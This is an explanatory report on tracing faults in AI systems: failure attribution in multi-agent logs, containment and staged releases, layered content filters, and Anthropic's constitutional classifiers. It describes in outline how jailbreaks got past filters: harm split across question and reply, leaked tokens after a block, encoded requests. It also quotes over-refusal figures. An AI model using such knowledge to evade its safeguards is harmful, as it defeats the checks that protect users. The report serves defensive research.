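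The task is to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Zhang and colleagues call an action a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they count the earliest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels before the group discussed them.

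Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same answers in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was worse on longer logs, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

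*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a log can mislead its reader. A team of AI agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3, an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results, but no error message. It tried again at step 21 and failed again. A language model that read the log attributed the failure to a step in between, where an agent had tried to open a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

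Ge and colleagues used the idea behind Tarantula and Ochiai. They ran each failed task another 20 times, had a language model sort the logs into comparable actions, and scored each action by how often it appeared in failed and successful runs. Their formula also adjusts for some agents acting more often than others. The method identified the right agent 57.6 per cent of the time and the right action 29.4 per cent. Plain Tarantula scored below 3 per cent on both, because it needs successful runs for comparison and a team that can't do a task may fail it every time. Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average.

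Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how information passes from step to step. Their method works backwards from the final answer, marks where a mistake entered and where later steps merely repeated it, and identifies agents that got stuck in loops. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model then judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have made the task succeed.

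The table compares these methods on Who&When. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
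| Zhang and colleagues, halving the log | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| Ge and colleagues, 20 reruns | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Liao and colleagues, tracing errors | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the assembled teams, all three 2025 prompting methods found the step less often than random guessing would have. The method of Ge and colleagues looks strongest at finding the step in Magentic-One's failures, but it had two advantages. It needs the correct answer to each question, which the other methods in the table did not use, and it groups similar actions, so a search and its repeat eighteen steps later can count as one step.

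### What fuller records add

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that incomplete logs limit these methods. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. They judge that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of its failures from outputs alone. An agent that reports a wrong figure, for example, may have misread its source or received the wrong figure from an earlier agent.

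The researchers collected 220 new failures from three systems and recorded everything, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the layout of the system. They then tested how well faults could be located when parts of the record were hidden. With outputs alone, their best method for analysing fixed records named the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. With the full record, it reached 66 and 30 per cent. Letting the investigating agent also rerun the system from a suspected step raised the figures only slightly, to 67 and 33 per cent. So most of the improvement came from storing the inputs, which usually takes far fewer resources than keeping a system ready to rerun.

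Training a model on labelled failures also helps. The specialized model that Jiang, Ran and colleagues trained in *ASCon* (2026) identified the right agent 81.0 per cent of the time and the right step 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 and 32.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model from 2026, on the same test. The test uses different failures from Who&When, so these figures don't belong in the table above. The project behind the test set also produced some of its failures by planting faults, and the Java results are a reason not to assume similar accuracy on natural faults.

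Liao and colleagues obtained their main results with GPT-4o, and current models may well do better. However, when they tried three more recent open-weight models in their method, all three found fewer decisive steps than GPT-4o.

### Are named components enough?

Names and boundaries help developers locate faults. In Magentic-One's failures, a random guess identifies the right agent 12 per cent of the time, and the best method in the table does so 74 per cent of the time. But knowing which agent failed may not be enough for a developer to know what to change. If the web-searching agent was at fault, the repair could be a clearer instruction, a better search tool or a different model.

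Naming a component also does not settle which one should have prevented the failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is the invention, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would instead blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker let the invention through.

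Correcting any one layer would have been enough to prevent the charity's missed block. The fault therefore lies in the input filter under the rule that favours the earliest error, and in the output filter under the rule about the last chance to recover. Neither rule is wrong, but an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which one the graders used. Even with a written rule, the experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues did not always agree at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

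Faults are also harder to locate when their symptoms appear much later. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues could locate 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of the run, but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A poor plan at the start may cause no visible trouble until several agents have acted on it. Dormant faults in other machines behave similarly, and a boundary around the planner does not make its mistakes visible any sooner.

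The names can also hide a fault that agents share. In the assembled teams, every agent ran on GPT-4o. If that model tends to misread dates, the web searcher may fail on Monday and the file reader on Tuesday. Each failure will be correctly logged under a different agent, although the defect lies in the weights they share. An engineer could spot it by looking at many failures together and noticing the same kind of mistake under several names.

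Looking at many failures is also useful because methods that are unreliable case by case can still identify the agent that causes the most failures. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did this for Magentic-One, correctly identifying its web-browsing agent. A developer can use that result to decide what to improve next, though it doesn't help someone investigating a single serious incident.

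Naming components helps locate faults, but each component also needs recorded inputs and a written statement of what it is supposed to catch. The benchmarks don't show how well this works for safety, because their failures are wrong answers and unfinished tasks, which an answer key or a software test can detect. A harmful reply may need a human judge to identify it before anyone can trace its cause.

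### Containing a fault before anyone finds it

An operator cannot always wait for a diagnosis, especially if it takes 105 minutes and is wrong half the time. Containment limits the damage in the meantime. Depending on its design, it can preserve or destroy the evidence engineers will need later.

Wahbe and colleagues confine untrusted code to a region of memory in which every address begins with the same digits. They describe two ways to keep the code from writing or jumping outside the region, both of which add instructions to the code. One checks each address and halts the program if the address lies outside the region, which identifies the offending instruction. The other is faster and overwrites the leading digits of each address so that it always falls inside the region. This protects the rest of the system equally well, but the faulty code keeps running and nobody learns which instruction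 went wrong.

The charity has a similar choice for its output filter. When a draft contains a calorie target, the filter could block the draft, store it and alert an engineer, or it could silently replace the sentence with a harmless one. Users get the same protection either way. But with silent replacement, the model could get steadily worse for months without anyone noticing, until it produced a draft that the filter did not recognize.

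Operating systems contain faults by running programs as separate processes, each with its own memory. If one crashes, the others can continue, and the system can record which process crashed and save a copy of its memory. The charity could run the model and each filter as separate processes. Text would then have to pass between them through a channel that engineers can record, so the separation would also create the boundaries needed to locate faults.

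Automatic restarts can undo some of this benefit. Suppose certain long messages crash the input filter, the system restarts it within two seconds, and the connecting code lets messages through in the meantime. Users will occasionally get harmful replies, but an engineer who tests the filter afterward will find it working. Logging each restart with the message that preceded it would reveal the pattern.

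### Staged releases and kill switches

With a staged release, engineers send a new version to a small share of users before giving it to everyone. This limits how many people a bad version can harm. It also provides the variation that coverage lacks inside a model, because some conversations use the new version and others don't. Suppose the charity retrains its model and gives the new version to some users chosen at random. Of 20 conversations, the new version handles 8, including all 4 that fail. It scores 0.80 under Tarantula and 0.71 under Ochiai, whereas "the language model", which ran in all 20, scored 0.50 and 0.45. The result implicates the retraining, which the charity can undo, though it still doesn't implicate any particular weight.

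The random choice matters because the new version might otherwise go to volunteers who ask harder questions, and so fail more often without being any worse. The charity should also release one change at a time. If the new model arrived together with a new filter threshold, the comparison could not show which of them caused a difference in failures. FoloToy had the same problem after it changed several things in its bear at once.

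A small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. If a new version gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations, a first stage of 2,000 conversations has an 82 per cent chance of showing no harmful replies. By the time failures appear, everyone may have the new version, leaving no old one to compare it with. Keeping a small group of users on the old version for longer would preserve the comparison. Engineers also tend to stage new code more carefully than new data or settings, which can do just as much damage. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, for example, a faulty data file spread across the company's network.

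A kill switch disables a component, or the whole system, within seconds. Disabling a single component also serves as an ablation. Switching off the entire chatbot, as NEDA did with Tessa, stops every failure and so does not show where any of them came from. An operator in a hurry may also switch off several components together, and must then turn them back on one at a time to find out which ones caused the failure.

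A kill switch is risky for a safeguard, because turning the safeguard off can expose users to the harm it was meant to prevent. The charity could instead replace a suspect filter with last month's version, which would keep some protection and let it compare the two. It should save the logs, version numbers and recent conversations before changing anything, since resetting a component may erase the state that caused the failure.

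Containing a fault quickly can make it harder to locate. An operator who stops a fault after one harmful reply has only one failing run to study, and with only one failing run, Smytzek and Zeller's extra features did no better than random weights. But if the operator has stored the conversation and the exact version of every component, engineers can reproduce the failure in a test system and vary the user's wording to collect as many failing runs as they need, without exposing users to more harm.

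## Experiments on layered external filters

External filters sit at clear boundaries, so a failure in a stack of them should be easy to trace. In practice, this depends on what the stack records and whether engineers can rerun a case with one layer changed.

### What one request leaves in the log

Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes the filters around the language models that Microsoft hosts for other companies. Suppose the charity runs its chatbot on this service, and the father asks how to cook for his daughter. The input filter rates his question as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Other checks look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. The record lists each result and whether it led to a block. If the question gets through, the record also includes separate ratings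 for the model's reply.

The table compares Microsoft's sample records with what an engineer would want to have.

| Entry | In the sample records? | What an engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Yes | What kind of harm the filter suspected |
| Rule | Only for the customer's own blocklists | Which list matched, but not which term on it |
| Score | Only as one of four severity levels | Roughly how close the decision was |
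| Threshold | No | Whether another setting would have let the text through |
| Filter version | No | Whether the filter changed between two cases |

The charity can fill in the threshold itself by saving its settings with their dates, since Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* lists three blocking levels for customers to choose from. The missing version number is a bigger problem. If the father gets an answer in March and an apology in April, the charity cannot tell from these records whether Microsoft updated the filter in between. It could run a fixed set of test questions through the filter every day, which would at least show when the filter changed.

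### Finding the layer behind a false refusal

Suppose the record shows that the input filter rated the father's question medium for self-harm and blocked it. The model might also have refused to answer, or the output filter might have blocked the reply. Microsoft offers approved customers an "annotate only" setting, in which the filters rate text without blocking it. The charity can replay the question with this setting to get the input filter's rating, the model's reply and the output filter's rating in one run.

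A refusal by the model itself is harder to identify. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by the filter from refusals by the model without rerunning anything. In their systems, a filter that blocks a request replaces the model's reply with a fixed sentence. They counted exact copies of that sentence as blocks and had another model judge which of the remaining replies were refusals. The charity could do the same if it first gave each filter its own wording or an internal code, since its filters and its model now return almost the same apology.

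In one test, two filters were each used with the same model on 100 harmful requests sent as images. With a filter that could read images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the filter itself blocked 99 of them. With a text-only filter, the system refused 91, but all of those refusals came from the model and the filter blocked nothing. The similar totals hid this difference. In a related test, text-only filters also passed all 200 harmless requests sent as images, because the surrounding code dropped each image before calling the filter. Such a filter receives only a placeholder sentence, so retraining it to judge better would not help.

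Engineers can also blame the wrong layer if a replay changes more than they intended. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences that protect an AI agent's memory from planted text. An earlier version of the study had found that one of them, which screens memories as the agent retrieves them, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but those runs had also used a different language model from the baseline. Changing the model without adding any defence lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, leaving a drop of 1.5 points attributable to the defence. Neither drop was clearly distinguishable from chance.

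Even an unchanged system's results vary from run to run. Two of Bhowmik's defences never blocked anything, yet accuracy on one conversation was 6 points above the baseline with one of them installed and 9 points above it with the other. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reran 700 prompts with the random choice of words switched off, and 6.3 per cent of the replies still differed. An engineer should therefore rerun the original configuration as well as the altered one.

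Replaying a failure from a long conversation needs to include earlier messages. In another of Bhowmik's conversations, a defence blocked one message, and the agent stored different memories from then on. Only 31 per cent of its later answers matched the baseline's word for word. If the charity's chatbot remembers earlier messages, replaying only the father's last question may not reproduce the refusal.

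### Why the right layer may not be enough

Knowing which filter blocked a reply does not always show what triggered the filter. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an output filter, lists "prompt-driven firing" among the filter's errors, meaning it reacts to the user's question. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, reports a similar error. When a leading filter judged replies with and without the question, a harmful question made it more likely to flag the reply, whether or not the reply was harmful. The charity could run the same comparison on a recipe its output filter had blocked. If the filter passes the recipe without the question, the recipe alone did not trigger the block.

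The fault may also lie in the filter's placement. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, raised false alarms in 2.68 per cent of cases when it checked the agent at the perception stage and in 18.39 per cent at the planning stage. An engineer who blamed the model and replaced it might have done better to move it to the perception stage, though a check that raises fewer alarms may also miss more attacks.

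### What an early block hides

When an early layer blocks a prompt, the log contains no evidence of how the later layers would have handled it. Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows how misleading this gap can be. In early 2025, the security company tested three commercial platforms, using the same language model on each and setting every filter to its strictest level. It used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before.

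| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Jailbreak replies blocked at output, input filter on | The same, input filter off | Harmful replies that got through, input filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

In normal operation, Platform 3's output filter appeared to do nothing because the input filter's earlier blocks hid both its usefulness and its weakness. An operator might have removed it to save money. With the input filters off, the model declined 109 of the jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful replies for each output filter to catch. Platform 3's output filter caught eight of them and missed six.

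They also made the input filter look more important than it was. Platform 3's input filter blocked 114 jailbreaks, but when it was switched off, only six harmful replies reached the user, because the model and the output filter stopped the rest. These are small numbers, and the figures for Platform 1 are slightly inconsistent, since 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed make 116, not 123.

An operator can avoid this kind of masking by running a sample of blocked requests through the later layers in a test system, where no user will see the replies. This takes some computing time and requires storing some harmful text. Sorting the blocks by topic can also help. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, and that pattern gives an engineer a much better lead than any single prompt would.

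Separate records for each layer can also reveal a fault that users have not noticed. In Bhowmik's study, the defence that screened retrieved memories withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions. An audit of 50 such decisions found that 48 had no justification in the content. Only three of them had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

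### Refusals that no layer produces alone

Testing each layer separately to avoid masking may not show how the whole stack behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023. Two check the prompt for unusual text, one is a guard model that classifies prompts and replies, and two read the main model's activations. The other two affect how the model answers, one through a system prompt that encourages refusal and the other by running several scrambled copies of the user's prompt and taking a majority vote.

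The researchers estimated the stack's behaviour from tests of each layer alone, then measured it directly. For harmless prompts, they assumed that the stack refuses any prompt that at least one layer refuses. For attacks, they assumed that a harmful request succeeds only if attackers could get it past every layer separately.

| Test | Estimate from single layers | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, of 100 | 60% | 83% |
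| Harmless prompts refused, of 400 from a benchmark of needless refusals | 90% | 99.5% |
| Successful attacks, without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Successful attacks, all seven layers | 2% | 2% |

Of the 83 harmless prompts that the stack refused in the smaller test, 23 passed every layer when each layer ran alone. More than a quarter of the false refusals therefore could not be traced to a single layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to the system prompt and the voting procedure, which change what the model generates and what other layers then process. That explanation is plausible, but an engineer would have to remove the layers in different combinations to confirm it.

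Removing one layer at a time can also mislead. With only the guard model installed, the system refused 26 of the harmless prompts. Removing the guard model from the full stack lowered refusals only from 83 to 82, because other layers refused nearly all the same prompts. An engineer relying on that ablation would wrongly conclude that the guard model contributed little to the refusals. Seven layers have 128 on-off combinations, which an engineer could test for one serious incident but not for every complaint.

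The effect of filters also depends on the main model. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate simulated control rooms. Switching on the full set of filters lowered the attack success rate by up to 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. *NRT-Bench* suggests that the filters respond only to structured messages, such as requests for action, and that Claude put more of the harmful content in ordinary prose. This could explain why the filters failed to help, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them on. Whatever the cause, an operator who changes the main model should test the filters again.

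### Layers that miss the same requests

A simple way to estimate a stack's miss rate is to multiply the miss rates of its layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in which a model lets through 40 per cent of attacks, an input filter 30 per cent and an output filter 50 per cent, so all three together let through 6 per cent. By the same calculation, three layers that each miss 10 per cent would let through only 0.1 per cent, but this assumes that their misses are independent. If all three miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get through, as many as with one layer.

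Most real stacks probably fall somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share of requests that get past both as

> *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs. If each layer misses 10 per cent, 1 per cent gets past both when *ρ* is 0, 3.7 per cent when it is 0.3, and 10 per cent when it is 1.

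Layers can miss the same requests without sharing a defect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful requests are well disguised, and each of three layers independently misses 82 per cent of the disguised requests and 2 per cent of the others. Each layer then misses 10 per cent overall, but about 55 requests (5.5 per cent), nearly all of them disguised, get past all three.

Something similar may explain much of the overlap in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. They recorded which harmful requests an attacker could get past each layer after adapting the wording to that layer. The correlation between two layers averaged 0.585, excluding the guard model. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.620, and controlling for the difficulty of each request removed 71 per cent of the correlation between layers. The experiment therefore cannot show that the layers share a flaw.

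This makes it harder for an engineer to act on a single missed request, because every layer failed to block it and the layers may have no common fault to repair. Sorting many missed requests by type would be more useful. In the example above, it would show that the stack needs a layer that recognizes disguised requests.

Other tests suggest where layered filters may fail together. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filter models and found that encoding a request made its harmful intent harder for them to detect. The leading filter in *SEA-SafeguardBench* did poorly on harmful replies to innocent-looking questions, which are the questions an input filter is most likely to let through. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse safeguards, but filters that look quite different can still have the same weakness.

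Attackers can also change their methods, so a miss rate measured against one attack may not hold for another. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack let through 3 per cent of attempts by one automated attack. A different attack succeeded 19 per cent of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask the same question about ways of training and building models. They compare seven alignment techniques, which aim to make a model itself behave well, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The comparison is based on published work and arguments, not on an experiment. They judge that three techniques, including training on human feedback, could fail under the same five conditions, and that six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalizes from its training in a dangerous way.

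They call the analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are questionable. Their table lists one technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The findings also do not carry over to external filters, which they did not study. The charity could still use the method by listing the conditions in which each of its layers would probably fail and looking for conditions that more than one layer shares.

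### Who should see which layer fired

Telling users which layer blocked them could help attackers work out which safeguard to try to bypass next. The charity can keep that information in internal logs and still use it for repairs. The father could get a general apology with a case number, which staff could use to look up the input filter's rating and correct the mistake.

Commercial services already allow something like this. Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt contains a general message about its content policy and a detailed record that names the blocklist. The customer's software receives both, and the customer can decide how much to pass on. Secrecy gives only partial protection, since Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite research in which outsiders could usually tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. Secrecy also means the father must rely on the charity's account of what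 went wrong, unless the charity lets an independent reviewer examine the log.

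## Experiments on constitutional classifiers

If a constitutional classifier blocks the father's question, an engineer could in principle trace the decision back through the classifier's training, examples and written rules to find where it went wrong.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first such system, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. The researchers tested nearly every stage of building the system, but most tests measured average performance and did not trace individual mistakes.

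### Faults from the rules to the live decision

Developers begin by listing forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medicines. The charity might forbid calorie targets and permit family recipes but overlook meals for someone in recovery. To find a missing rule, its staff could sort false refusals by topic and look for a cluster that no rule covers. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues similarly reduced false refusals by adding permitted topics that a previous classifier had tended to block.

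A gap in the permitted list can also let attacks through. Including examples generated from that list improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40 per cent, probably because developers limit how many harmless messages a classifier may block. If the classifier confuses chemistry homework with weapons work, they have to raise the threshold for blocking to stay within the limit, and more attacks get through. An engineer who saw only those attacks would probably search the forbidden list for the fault and not find it there.

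Next, a language model trained to answer any request writes questions and replies for each topic. The developers remove accidental refusals, then translate, rephrase and disguise the examples to add variety. Some examples may be mislabeled, which people can discover by reading a sample. Sharma and colleagues left one source of examples out of their later system because its supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics.

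Examples can also differ from what real users write, and developers need realistic messages to detect this. The 2025 classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in the standard MMLU test, but 26 per cent of the much harder ones in GPQA. The training data might have contained too little advanced chemistry. However, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them mainly to the small classifier's limited ability. That is plausible, though a larger model might also perform well despite poor examples.

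Developers train the classifier from an existing language model, whose earlier training may affect how the classifier behaves. Sharma and colleagues varied the starting model and kept the examples and settings the same. Classifiers did best when they started from a model with no safety training, probably because safety-trained models had already learned a broader idea of harm than the one in the rules. Because nothing else changed, this result is among the paper's clearest evidence about where a fault can enter.

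The threshold is the easiest part to check, because an engineer can apply a new one to stored scores without retraining. The first prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its developers had prioritised robustness. A later version refused about 1.7 per cent, but the developers had also lengthened the permitted list and added more kinds of disguise to the examples, so the new thresholds may explain only part of the drop. If no threshold separates the father's question from requests for diet plans, the fault arose at an earlier stage.

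Finally, the system has to decide while the model is still writing. The output classifier produced a new score after every token, one of the small pieces of text that a model generates, and the system stopped the reply once a score crossed the threshold. Since such a system can correctly block a harmful reply but do so too late, Sharma and colleagues collected 10,000 replies to attacks and looked at those the output classifier had blocked. They cut each one off where the system would have stopped it and graded the text that a user would already have read. In 117 cases, that text contained harmful information.

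### Tracing a failure to the classifier, or to a rule

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. One report seemed to contain such a jailbreak, but an investigation found that the classifier had flagged the harmful content and the software around it had kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this. A record of when the classifier flagged a reply and when the last token was sent is enough to identify this kind of fault.

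The researchers also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from these attacks. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and one with safety training to about 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. Most of the protection came from the classifiers rather than the model's safety training. The output classifier's contribution looks small partly because it could only catch what the other safeguards had missed.

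These results concern whole components. No published study appears to have traced an individual wrong decision to a particular rule. The closest experiment removed the examples for one group of rules at a time and retrained the classifiers. The groups covered harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, which these classifiers were not supposed to block. Every removal made the classifiers worse, but no group had the greatest effect on both classifiers. Each group contained dozens of rules, so finding the most influential group would still not have identified the rule responsible for a mistake. Examples written for one rule probably also teach a classifier about neighbouring topics, in which case some mistakes will not be caused by any single rule.

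Developers can nevertheless repair a classifier through its rules. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions triggered the classifier about 85 per cent less often. But Anthropic revised the rules as a set and reported no results for any single rule, so the case provides little evidence that developers can trace a failure to a particular rule.

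A fairly simple experiment could test localizability directly. One team would secretly delete a rule, generate training examples from the remaining rules and train a classifier on them. A second team would then try to identify the missing rule from the classifier's mistakes. With 50 rules, a random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time. The first team should train several classifiers from each version of the rules, because two training runs on the same rules may disagree about borderline messages.

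### From two classifiers to one

In automated tests, the improved 2025 system refused more than 95 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Its main weakness was that the output classifier assessed replies without the user's question, and the input classifier assessed questions without the reply.

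*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past separate input and output classifiers by spreading the harm across an exchange so that each side looked harmless when read alone. This is an interaction failure, because an engineer could read both classifiers' records and agree with both verdicts but still not have explained the harmful exchange.

The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the user's message, then checks that message together with the reply as the model writes it. They trained it the same way as the old input classifier and paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows the results for these two systems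 and two later ones.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

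Attackers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate per query of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. They found two in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the separate classifiers' rate. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, attackers would still have found two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance.

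Besides the context, the comparison also changed the guarded model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the separate classifiers to Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier. Testing the larger model on the replies without the questions would have shown how much of the improvement came from its size. Missing context is still a convincing explanation, because it accounts for the particular attacks that had worked.

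### A cascade and a probe

The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of traffic, to the larger one, which decides whether to block them.

Failures combine in a cascade in the opposite way from the charity's stack of filters. The second stage never receives what the first stage lets through, so a mistake at either stage is enough to miss an attack. A false refusal requires the first stage to escalate a harmless exchange and the second stage to block it. When the guard misses an attack, the log makes it easy to tell which stage failed. The first stage failed to escalate the exchange if the log contains no second-stage score, and the second stage misjudged it if there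 is one.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations without changing them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

> *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* and *b* are numbers set in training, and a higher *z* means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The system smooths the score over successive tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. On a fixed collection of attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

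Their scores were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks than either did alone. But both had learned from examples based on the same rules, so both could still miss a topic that the rules left out.

The final system escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic and then combines the two scores:

> *z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

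This makes it harder to tell which component caused a false refusal. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0, and the father's question gets 3 from the probe and −2 from the classifier. The final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, so the system blocks the question even though the classifier alone would have let it through. An engineer with both scores can see that the probe was responsible, but one with only the total might retrain the wrong component. The probe also affects the outcome twice, first by escalating the question and then by outweighing the classifier.

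Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic in "shadow" mode, in which a system records its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, while their own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073 per cent, a like-for-like reduction of about a third. The two-stage cascade had an even lower rate. They also compare the final system's rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but that figure comes from a different classifier with different rules. The final system's main advantage is that it needs little computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it would add about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

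### Shared context and separable parts

This history could suggest that Anthropic gained robustness by making the parts less separate. It merged two classifiers into one, then made some of the judgement depend on the activations of the guarded model. Attackers found vulnerabilities less often after each change, although the last result is based on a single vulnerability.

The cascade is a counterexample because it added a stage with its own score and threshold, yet the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities stayed at 0.9 per 100,000 queries. Developers can apparently add a boundary without losing robustness, as long as the parts on both sides of it receive the whole exchange. The evidence is imperfect, because the researchers also used newer models for the classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards for attackers. The newer models might have made up for some robustness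 that the cascade lost. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

So robustness seems to have depended on shared context, and a system with shared context can still keep separate records. Merging the input and output classifiers removed the clue of which one had fired. But an exchange classifier scores the user's message before the reply begins and then scores the reply in batches. If the charity saved these scores as they came in, it could see whether the father's question or something in the recipe had triggered the block.

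Merging the classifiers can even make some failures easier to trace. With separate classifiers, an attack spread across a question and its reply may leave no component clearly at fault. An exchange classifier is responsible for judging the two together, so if such an attack gets through, that classifier has failed. Likewise, the charity could trace its failure more easily if one filter were responsible for the whole five-message conversation that added up to a diet plan.

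Failures are harder to localize with the probe than with a separate classifier. An engineer can replay a separate classifier on stored text, but replaying a probe requires running the same version of the main model to recreate its activations. Replacing the main model also changes those activations, so developers have to train a new probe each time. If false refusals rise after an upgrade, the cause could be the model's own behaviour, the new probe or both. Anthropic could narrow this down by keeping the old model and probe and running the same questions through the old and new pairs.

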